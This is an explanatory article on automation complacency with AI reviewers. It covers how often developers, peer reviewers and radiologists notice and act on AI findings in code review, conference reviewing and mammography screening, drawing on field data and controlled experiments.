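# Automation complacency and AI reviewers: whether people read automated warnings, and how presentation changes that

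## From a flagged problem to a human decision

Automation complacency means checking an automated system, or the work it covers, less than the risk calls for because the system is usually right. Much of the early research came from aviation, where computers took over navigation and fault detection and left pilots to watch the computers. The same problem later appeared in medicine and computer security, and it now arises with AI reviewers. These are AI systems that inspect work or planned actions, such as computer code, a contract, a chest X-ray or the commands an AI agent is about to run, and report possible problems to a person. Each possible problem reported is a finding, and the finding as shown on the screen is a warning. The person, called the human reviewer, then decides what to do.

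Much AI safety policy depends on a human overseer. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to watch for their own tendency to over-rely on automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that assigning an overseer does not by itself produce reliable oversight, and that developers rarely ask whether reliable oversight is possible in a given system.

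### A one-line change to a login service

Most software teams review code before it goes live. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, a page that shows the old and new lines together. A colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it to be merged into the shared code. AI tools have made writing code much faster than reading it. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of an AI reviewer, that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that reviewers were skimming many pull requests.

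The announcement describes a case in which a developer changed one line in a production service. The edit looked like the kind that normally gets a quick approval, but the AI reviewer marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the check on who is logging in. The fix went in before the merge, and the developer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

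This is a success story chosen by a vendor, and the same change could go wrong. Suppose the reviewer is a colleague with six other pull requests waiting. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, the finding appears as a comment beside the line, with a severity label and a collapsed section that the colleague must click to see the reasoning. The tool never blocks the merge, and the colleague can dismiss the finding by resolving its comment thread without changing the code. GitHub's competing product, Copilot code review, works in much the same way, and by default its comments do not count as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the merge. If they leave that option off,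 a person still makes the final decision, but neither product's default settings require that person to look at the findings.

### The steps between the defect and the fix

To save the login service, the AI reviewer has to flag the defect. The colleague then has to notice the warning, read and understand it, recognize that it is right, and withhold approval until someone fixes the line.

This way of breaking up the problem comes from older research on product labels and safety signs. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets out the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which Wogalter and others introduced in 1999. In C-HIP, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, and the warning must get through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it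 changes behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that splits attention into switching to the warning and staying on it long enough to take in the message. Processing continues from one stage to the next unless something blocks it.

Lorrie Cranor, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted the model to software in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. She added the receiver's capabilities, because people sometimes cannot follow a warning's instructions, and interference, because an attacker or a technical fault can stop a message from arriving. She also pointed out that when software displays a warning properly, designers easily overlook users' failure to notice it. She cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon.

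The login change can fail at any of these points. The colleague may scroll past the comment, or open it and give up halfway. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had set up a tool to show AI comments one at a time because they couldn't tolerate scrolling back through 15 at once. The colleague may read the whole comment but not know the login code well enough to understand it, or understand it but wrongly decide that the AI reviewer has misread the code. Or they may agree with the warning and approve the change anyway because a release is due within the hour.

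Cranor offered her framework as something close to a checklist rather than a precise theory of the mind, and warned that people skip some steps and repeat others. Treating the steps as a strict sequence is therefore a simplification, though it allows some useful arithmetic.

### The chance that a real problem gets fixed

Take a change that contains a real problem. Let F stand for the AI reviewer flagging it, N for the human reviewer noticing the warning, R for reading and understanding it, and A for judging it correctly and acting on it. The chance that the warning leads to a fix is then

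P(fixed through the warning) = P(F) × P(N | F) × P(R | F, N) × P(A | F, N, R)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(N | F) is the chance that the person notices a warning given that the AI reviewer raised one. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Problems remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer flags the problem | 0.80 | 800 |
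| The human reviewer notices the warning | 0.60 | 480 |
| The human reviewer reads and understands it | 0.80 | 384 |
| The human reviewer judges it correctly and acts | 0.75 | 288 |

In this example, an AI reviewer that finds 80% of problems leads to fixes for 28.8% of them. It misses 200 of the 1,000 problems, and another 512 are flagged but never fixed. Raising the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase the share fixed to 34.2%, while raising the noticing rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase it to 43.2%. Even a perfect detector would reach only 36% if nothing else changed. Because the rates multiply, a given percentage improvement in any one of them improves the share fixed by the same percentage, and the lowest rate has the most room to rise.

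The terms also affect one another. An AI reviewer set to catch more problems will often also report more false ones, and people who see many false warnings may read fewer warnings overall. If raising detection from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered noticing from 0.6 to 0.5, the total would be 28.5%, slightly worse than before.

The formula also leaves out problems that people find without the warning. Suppose the human reviewer would catch 30% of problems with no AI reviewer, and still catches 30% of those that remain unfixed after the warnings. Warnings and human review together then deal with about 50% of problems. If the human reviewer stops looking because the AI reviewer has already checked the code, the total falls to 28.8%, slightly below the 30% the person would catch alone.

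### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

That drop in the person's own checking is called automation complacency. In the login case, the colleague has watched the AI reviewer perform well for months, sees no warnings on the change and approves it after a glance at the title. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The colleague is in that position, with six other pull requests waiting.

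Automation bias means giving automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. For example, the colleague might approve a change because the AI reviewer's summary rates it as ready, even though the login tests fail. Researchers disagree about how far this differs from complacency. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats the two terms as interchangeable for simplicity. The distinction is useful in practice because putting the test results in plain view could help a complacent colleague who may never open them, but a biased colleague can see the failure and still side with the AI reviewer.

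Both tendencies lead to errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the AI reviewer passes over the broken login line and the colleague misses it too. A commission error is following a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, the colleague might approve the change even though tests are failing, or break the login by accepting the AI reviewer's "correction" to a working line that had passed its tests.

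The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in a simple flight simulation, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six events where the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 among students working without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The students thought the aid less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not explain this well. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, even though it led to errors that people working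 alone rarely made. The participants were students doing an artificial task, so the exact rates should not be applied to professional code review.

### Responding to warnings and responding to silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system warns, as when the colleague sees the critical finding on the login line and withholds approval. Reliance means not acting or checking when the system gives no warning, as when the colleague sees no findings and approves the code without reading it.

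Acting on warnings and relying on silence are separate habits, and a person can have either without the other. Imagine that most of the AI reviewer's comments have been about variable names, and the colleague has spent a month closing them unread. The login change then arrives with no comments, and the colleague takes this as a sign that all is well and approves it at once. A manager who looked only at responses to warnings would conclude that the AI reviewer had no influence on the colleague, even though the colleague was using its silence to decide which changes to read. Conversely, a careful colleague may act on every warning and also read every unflagged change in full.

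Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus through repetition. After a few hundred red markers, the colleague may no longer look at the one beside the login line, even if every marker was correct. Alert fatigue is the broader term for any decline in response among people who receive many warnings. Its causes can include habituation, overwork, or a reasonable belief, learned from experience, that most of the warnings are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, who stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough requests for permission.

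### Why an ignored warning may be a good decision

Ignoring a warning is sometimes the right decision. Checking one takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on the potential harm and on how often such warnings are right (their positive predictive value). During an outage, the colleague may sensibly merge an urgent repair to the login service and leave a complaint about a variable name for later. They may also know, for instance, that another service already performs the check the AI reviewer reports as missing. Anthropic's documentation suggests that teams cap the number of minor comments in a review and use a narrower definition of "important" for prototypes, which implies that some correct findings are not worth raising.

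Cranor cautioned that frequent, intrusive warnings about small hazards may lead people to ignore similar-looking warnings about serious ones. Someone who rightly skips forty review comments about naming may also skip the forty-first, which is about authentication.

For this reason, whether a warning was read and whether it was acted on are separate questions. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues report in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss security warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant. People also act on warnings without reading them. According to GitHub's instructions, a user can apply many of Copilot's suggested changes with a couple of clicks, so a developer could fix the login line without learning what was wrong with it, or apply a bad correction just as quickly.

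A resolved review thread looks the same whether a colleague considered the finding for ten minutes or never opened it. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect and takes this as a sign that they largely agree, but engineers also wouldn't mark findings they never read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which it treats as a possible sign of reduced attention. That may well be right, but the rate would also fall if people were reading just as closely and finding that an AI reviewer had already made their point.

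## How often people act on what AI reviewers flag

Developers may close a thread after carefully rejecting the finding or simply by reflex, so several research groups have looked at what happened to the code instead. They usually measure the addressing rate, the share of findings followed by a change that deals with them. Published rates for AI reviewers range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because some models are better and partly because the groups counted different things as a response.

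### Code changes after a comment

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI reviewers that GitHub projects can add to their workflow. They kept only English-language comments that opened a thread on a pull request the team later merged, which left 4,486 comments from four tools. For comparison, they used 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects and periods.

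They labelled each comment in two stages. First, they counted a comment as valid if it made at least one specific point that a developer could act on. Praise, summaries of the code and general advice such as "test thoroughly" did not qualify. Then, for each valid comment, they compared the file as reviewed with the file as merged and judged whether the changes had dealt with all, some or none of its points. A comment counted as addressed if the changes fully settled at least one point.

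People labelled whether 150 comments had been addressed. OpenAI models then labelled the full set and agreed with the human labels about 91% of the time. Most AI comments needed no such judgement because nobody changed the file again. This was true of 87% of comments from tools that review a whole file, 52% from tools that comment on a block of changed lines, and 8% of comments by people. This method would miss a fix made in a different file.

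| Source of comments | Where the comment sits | Addressed, of all comments | Addressed, of valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | Whole file | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole file | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| ai-codereviewer | Block of lines | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | Block of lines | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| People | Block of lines | 60% | 79% |

Later papers quote the rates in the third column, which are 0.9% to 4.2% for whole-file tools, 6.5% to 19.2% for tools that comment on blocks of lines, and 60% for human reviewers. The paper's discussion describes these as shares of valid comments, but they are shares of all comments, including those with nothing to act on, which made up 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's output. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, excludes those comments and a few whose outcome was unclear. The rate is still much higher for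 human reviewers, at 79% compared with about 9% for the four tools together.

The advantage of commenting on specific lines looks weaker in that column. One whole-file tool and one line-level tool tie at 7.1%, so the difference comes almost entirely from CodeRabbit's tool. That tool also gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview used a short generic prompt. These data can't separate the effect of a comment's position from the effect of its quality, though a comment beside the faulty line is surely easier to act on than one at the bottom of the file.

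Sun and colleagues also compared automatic reviews with reviews that a developer had to request, this time counting only valid comments. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers addressed 12.8% of comments from requested reviews (11 of 86) and 6.8% from automatic ones. Another tool showed a larger gap, but with only 18 comments from requested reviews. Across all four tools, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that automatic reviews flood developers with feedback. It is at least as likely that developers who request a review already intend to read it. If so, switching a tool to manual would do little for those who never request one.

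Developers with the fewest previous commits addressed 16% of valid AI comments on their work, while the most experienced group addressed 3%. The most experienced group also addressed 61% of valid comments from people, though there were only 28 of those. Experienced developers may make fewer of the mistakes that these tools can catch, or they may have stopped considering the tools' comments.

These tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are far weaker than current models, so the rates are out of date. Within ChatGPT-CodeReview alone, people addressed 5.5% of valid comments from GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% of those from GPT-4 models.

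### Replies to CodeRabbit

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied a newer version of CodeRabbit, by then the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. They used developers' replies to classify 31,073 comments in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025, leaving out comments that received no reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, passed 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The researchers also counted a comment as accepted if the developer promised to fix the problem later or opened a ticket for it, which Sun and colleagues' method would have missed.

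The researchers sorted the 17,500 rejections by reason:

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The point lay outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one case CodeRabbit warned that a page-loading routine could run forever, and the developer answered that the server decides whether there is another page to load. In another it asked for error handling, and the developer replied that none was intended in a prototype. The second comment was technically sound, and the refusal was also reasonable. In about two in five rejections, as in this one, the developer did not dispute the facts but did not want the change.

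These figures depend on developers' own judgments. The researchers checked GPT-5.1 against 297 replies they had sorted by hand, then used it to classify the replies. Neither they nor the model tested whether the developers were right, so a real defect that a developer dismissed as a false alarm was counted as one. Supposed false alarms made up 24% of the CodeRabbit comments that developers answered. Even with that caveat, this share is surprisingly high compared with Anthropic's report that engineers mark less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect. The tools differ, but so do developers' reasons for reporting a false alarm. A developer in an open discussion may want to explain a refusal to colleagues, whereas marking a finding as incorrect mostly helps the vendor.

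The larger gap in the CodeRabbit data is that developers replied to about 9% of the 332,693 comment threads the tool had opened in these projects. The people who replied are unlikely to be typical, since developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who simply fix the line. The share of comments that developers accepted could be anywhere from 3.4%, if they ignored every comment they left unanswered, to 94%, if they fixed every one. The study therefore gives a good account of why developers reject comments but almost no information about how many they ignored.

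Among answered comments, the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, which is some evidence of improvement.

### Closed threads and merged changes

Companies that measure their own tools tend to report rates between these extremes. The software company Atlassian found in 2025 that its engineers resolved between 36% and 43% of its AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved comments about design less often, because those tend to need wider changes or more discussion. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports a rate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written best practices. Both companies measured these rates by looking for later changes to the code.

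Lin and colleagues' findings on which kinds of comment people accept don't fully match Atlassian's. Developers in their study rejected 56.2% of comments about faults in how the code works and 56.7% of comments about keeping it easy to maintain. They more often called the first kind wrong and the second kind unwanted.

The highest rates come from counting closed threads. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if its thread was marked resolved on GitHub. By that measure, the rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. These tools are newer than those Sun and colleagues studied and may well deserve a better response, but the measure is also much easier to satisfy. AI agents closed 1,627 of the threads themselves.

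Counting only resolved comments also misses some that developers accepted. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 1,056 had received a reply, and the researchers read 470 of those exchanges. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never closed the thread. In another 112, the code reflected a deliberate design choice, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect.

Even when people must label each comment, the labels don't establish how often they acted on the comments. The appliance maker Beko introduced such a policy for its own AI reviewer, and *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers then labelled 73.8% of comments "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't Fix". The "Resolved" share was 55% in one project and 90% in another. Some developers may have picked "Resolved" for comments they had decided not to act on, because they had to pick a label and that one was convenient.

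Checking the commented lines is better than checking the thread, but it can still mislead. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts both. A developer reformats the file, and the comment now counts as outdated although the fault remains. The next revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third fixes the problem by moving the check to another part of the program, and a fourth breaks the check there without touching the commented lines. Alenezi built hundreds of similar artificial histories. A rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Because Alenezi designed the histories to include such cases, the figure shows that the rule can fail badly, but not how often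 it fails in real projects.

Merge rates are an even cruder measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests from a dataset of code written by AI agents. Teams merged 45.2% of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the second. The researchers link this to noisy feedback, because a keyword count found that in 60% of the closed, AI-only pull requests fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue. They did not run the same count on the merged, AI-only pull requests, so we can't tell whether those were less noisy. They also acknowledge that their result is a correlation. A simpler explanation is that people comment on changes they want, so the pull requests that no person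 discussed were already less likely to be merged.

### A randomised test with peer reviewers

Some of the changes that follow a comment would have happened anyway, and a control group is needed to show how many. In late 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, ran a large controlled experiment on an AI system that read peer reviewers' reports and suggested improvements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

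The system, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, the system posted its suggestions, usually three or four, in a comment that only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. The organisers randomly assigned 22,467 reports to the feedback group and 22,364 to the control group.

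Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group, which they updated without prompting. Counting every later edit as a response to the AI system would therefore credit it with many revisions that reviewers make on their own.

The two percentages are not quite comparable. In the feedback group, 3,521 reports received no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. If reviewers updated none of those reports, the update rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. The feedback clearly changed what some reviewers did, but most reviewers who received it left their reports unchanged.

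Reviewers used about 18% of the 69,836 suggestions. Three-quarters of reviewers used none, and the rest, who updated their reports, used 69% of theirs on average. If everyone had read the suggestions and picked out the good ones, we would expect many more people to have used one or two. Many reviewers may never have engaged with the feedback, or they may have read it all and decided that their report was good enough. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to make changes, perhaps because they had more time, or because organised people are also more conscientious.

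The suggestions seem to have been worth reading. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised report in 89 of 100 comparisons. But all 100 comparisons used reports by reviewers who had followed most of their suggestions, and the suggestions that other reviewers didn't use may have been less helpful.

### What the addressing rate leaves out

All of these numbers measure the end of a process in which someone notices a warning, reads it and decides what to do, so very different habits can produce the same number. Suppose two teams each receive 100 findings and fix 20. The first team reads all 100, finds that 80 are wrong or trivial, and fixes the rest. The second team has a much better AI reviewer, and 80 of its findings point to real problems, but the team opens only 25. It fixes the 20 real problems among them and never sees the other 60. Both teams have an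 addressing rate of 20%, but the first needs a more accurate reviewer, while the second needs to find out why its members leave most findings unopened.

A high rate can mislead in the same way. A developer may delete a faulty function because the feature is no longer needed, without having seen the comment about it. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), an industrial study, makes a similar point about research that judges AI reviewers by the code changes that follow, because those changes are little more than recorded responses.

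Counting only explicit responses can understate how many warnings people notice. At Google, developers gave a thumbs up, a thumbs down or another explicit response to only 2% of AutoCommenter's warnings in their code editors, but they moved the pointer over about half of them. Pointer movement is imperfect evidence, since a pointer can cross a warning on its way somewhere else. Many people may also read a warning and move on, particularly if it is long. About half of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reported length as a problem.

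In a trial at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft, reviewers looked at the AI's suggestions and still rejected most of them. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*. Their tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, drafted comments that the human reviewer could pass on to the author of the code, edit or discard. Over six weeks, 59 reviewers evaluated about 1,600 drafts. They accepted 8.1% at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, and marked a further 14.6% and 20.5% as valuable without using them. The tool added a median of 43 seconds of work per set of changes. An addressing rate would count the unused comments as failures, including those that reviewers had read and found valuable.

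At Ubisoft, 74% of the AI-drafted comments that reviewers accepted led to a later revision of the code, compared with 73% of the comments that people wrote. Sun and colleagues had found a wide gap between AI and human comments, but there was no such gap in this trial. Reviewers had already thrown out the weak drafts, and the rest reached the code's author through a colleague whose approval the author needed. The trial can't show which of these made the difference.

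## How people's own checking changes when an AI reviews first

Addressing rates cover only the problems that an AI reviewer flagged. Catching the others depends on how closely the human reviewer still reads the work, and people tend to read less closely when a system that is usually right has already checked it. Psychologists first measured this in flight simulators. Small experiments in mammography and code review suggest that skilled professionals do it too, although how much harm this does depends on what the AI misses.

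### Steady automation and lighter checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

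After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. The steady group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. They may have settled on a view of the routine and stopped updating it. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures were visible. People with two other jobs to do had stopped looking for them.

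Romeo and Conti cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found over-reliance in people with only one task. On that account, mental load matters more than the number of tasks, and people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. Code review fits this description because confirming that a change is safe can mean working out how several other files use it, which is hard even for a reviewer with no other task.

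Variation in an AI reviewer's reliability should keep people alert, but it is hard for them to see. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,800 past code changes that contained known bugs. The tools did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require reading other parts of the program, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code. Someone who has seen a tool review fifty small changes well therefore still knows little about how it will do on a large one.

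Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, uses a model of attention to explain results like those from the flight simulator. How much attention people give to the underlying evidence depends on their own disposition, their workload and how the system has behaved so far. If it has been reliable, they shift their attention to other tasks. Usually the system is right again, and they learn that skipping the check did no harm. When the system does fail, their attention is elsewhere, so they miss a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or act on a wrong alert (a commission error). Noticing a failure increases their attention again, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

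People can easily draw the wrong lesson from uneventful experience. Most changes to a login service are harmless, so a colleague who approves forty of them unread will probably see nothing break, even if the AI reviewer is useless. The colleague may still credit the reviewer with the good results.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. An operator with many things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. Moray counted low checking as complacency only if it fell below the optimal rate. People could also check too much, which he called scepticism.

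A simple version of the optimal rate compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that an unflagged change contains a serious problem, d the chance that a careful reading finds it, L the loss if nobody does, and C the cost of the reading. The reading is worthwhile when

p × d × L > C

Suppose one in 200 unflagged changes contains a serious problem, a careful reading finds half of these problems, and each missed problem creates 100 hours of work. Reading an unflagged change then saves 15 minutes on average, so a ten-minute reading is worthwhile. If a better AI reviewer leaves a serious problem in only one in 1,000 unflagged changes, the average saving falls to three minutes, and a ten-minute reading is no longer worthwhile. A colleague who stops reading at that point isn't complacent by Moray's standard.

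In practice the colleague doesn't know p. They could estimate it by reading unflagged changes and counting the problems they find, but they have stopped reading those changes. Complacency in this sense is partly a failure to find out how much checking is needed.

Experiments can meet Moray's objection by using tasks with a known standard for checking. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. An operator needed to inspect a particular set of readings before accepting each diagnosis. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could compare the readings each person opened with those the diagnosis required. This solves the measurement problem, although the researchers still had to decide that full verification was worth the effort.

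A control group offers a weaker answer. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the journal account of the student flight simulation described earlier. Students working alone missed almost none of the events that the aid failed to announce for the other group, so the gauges were not too much for one person to watch. Moray could still have replied that students with the aid were right to spend less effort on the gauges, since they gave slightly more correct responses over the whole session. Whether that was a good trade depends on which events they missed, because in a cockpit one missed engine fire would outweigh many correct responses to routine events.

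### Opening the evidence and following the system anyway

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students also followed many of the directives that their gauges contradicted. The gauges were in plain view, but the error rate doesn't show whether the students looked at them.

Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch used the life-support simulation and had the aid give a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. Some participants followed it. Some of these people had not opened all the readings they needed, as the attention model predicts. Others had opened readings that contradicted the aid and still acted on its diagnosis. The researchers distinguished two ways this could happen. People could notice the conflict and discount the reading, or they could look at the reading without taking in what it meant, much as a person can read a page while thinking about something else.

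It is difficult to tell whether someone explained away a failing test or looked at the result without absorbing it, since either way the record shows that they opened the right evidence. The remedies differ, though. Someone who explained the failure away needs a reason to doubt the AI reviewer, while someone who didn't absorb it may only need to look again.

Professionals also follow wrong advice even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

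| Experience of the radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping. Dratsch and colleagues also chose which suggestions would be wrong, and a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

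### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

When an AI reviewer flags nothing, the person has no claim to examine. The clearest recent evidence of how this affects professionals comes from an experiment by Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) summarise the same experiment in a conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*.

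Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with help from a commercial AI system made by Lunit, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more on a 0-to-100 scale of suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many of the system's mistakes. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked something in another 14. It was right about the other 26 cancers and six normal cases.

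On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The typical reader went from finding ten of these cancers to finding five or six.

Wrong prompts had a smaller effect, and in the opposite direction. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, median specificity, the share that readers correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when working alone, but only two did with three wrong AI prompts on the screen. The prompts had scores of 35, 35 and 10, so readers may have found them mildly reassuring. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had a sharply different result. There the AI suggested a category, which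 is already a complete answer, whereas a marked area with a low score leaves the reader to decide what it is.

The changes in gaze were much smaller than the changes in accuracy. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the wrongly marked cases, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

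A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The average over a whole image could hide a large drop at the site of the cancer. Readers may also have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, or looked at it without taking it in, as some people in Manzey's simulation did.

The study's design allows another explanation. Every reader worked without the AI first and with it second, and no comparison group read the images twice without it. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back for further tests the second time, they would have caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the researchers found. The AI may have caused that reluctance, but a control group would provide stronger evidence that it did. The experiment was also small, and the readers had little experience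 with AI support.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) also found that misses were harder to correct than false alarms. Four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women and could see what a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI, had marked. The second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed (38%) and overturned 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%). The gap is modest, and some of the missed cancers may have been hard for anyone to see, but a false alarm does mark a place for the second reader to check.

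AI support can still improve radiologists' overall performance. Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands found that radiologists with AI support were more accurate, and that they spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Focusing on flagged areas is a good strategy as long as the AI usually flags the right ones. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study of actual practice in which general radiologists found significantly more cancers with AI support.

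When readers find fewer of the cancers that an AI misses, the overall harm can be small or serious, depending on the AI's miss rate. As a rough calculation, suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham. They would then miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, their sensitivity on the 90 cancers that the AI marks would have to rise by about 3.6 points. In the Nottingham test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, it would have to rise by about 17 points.

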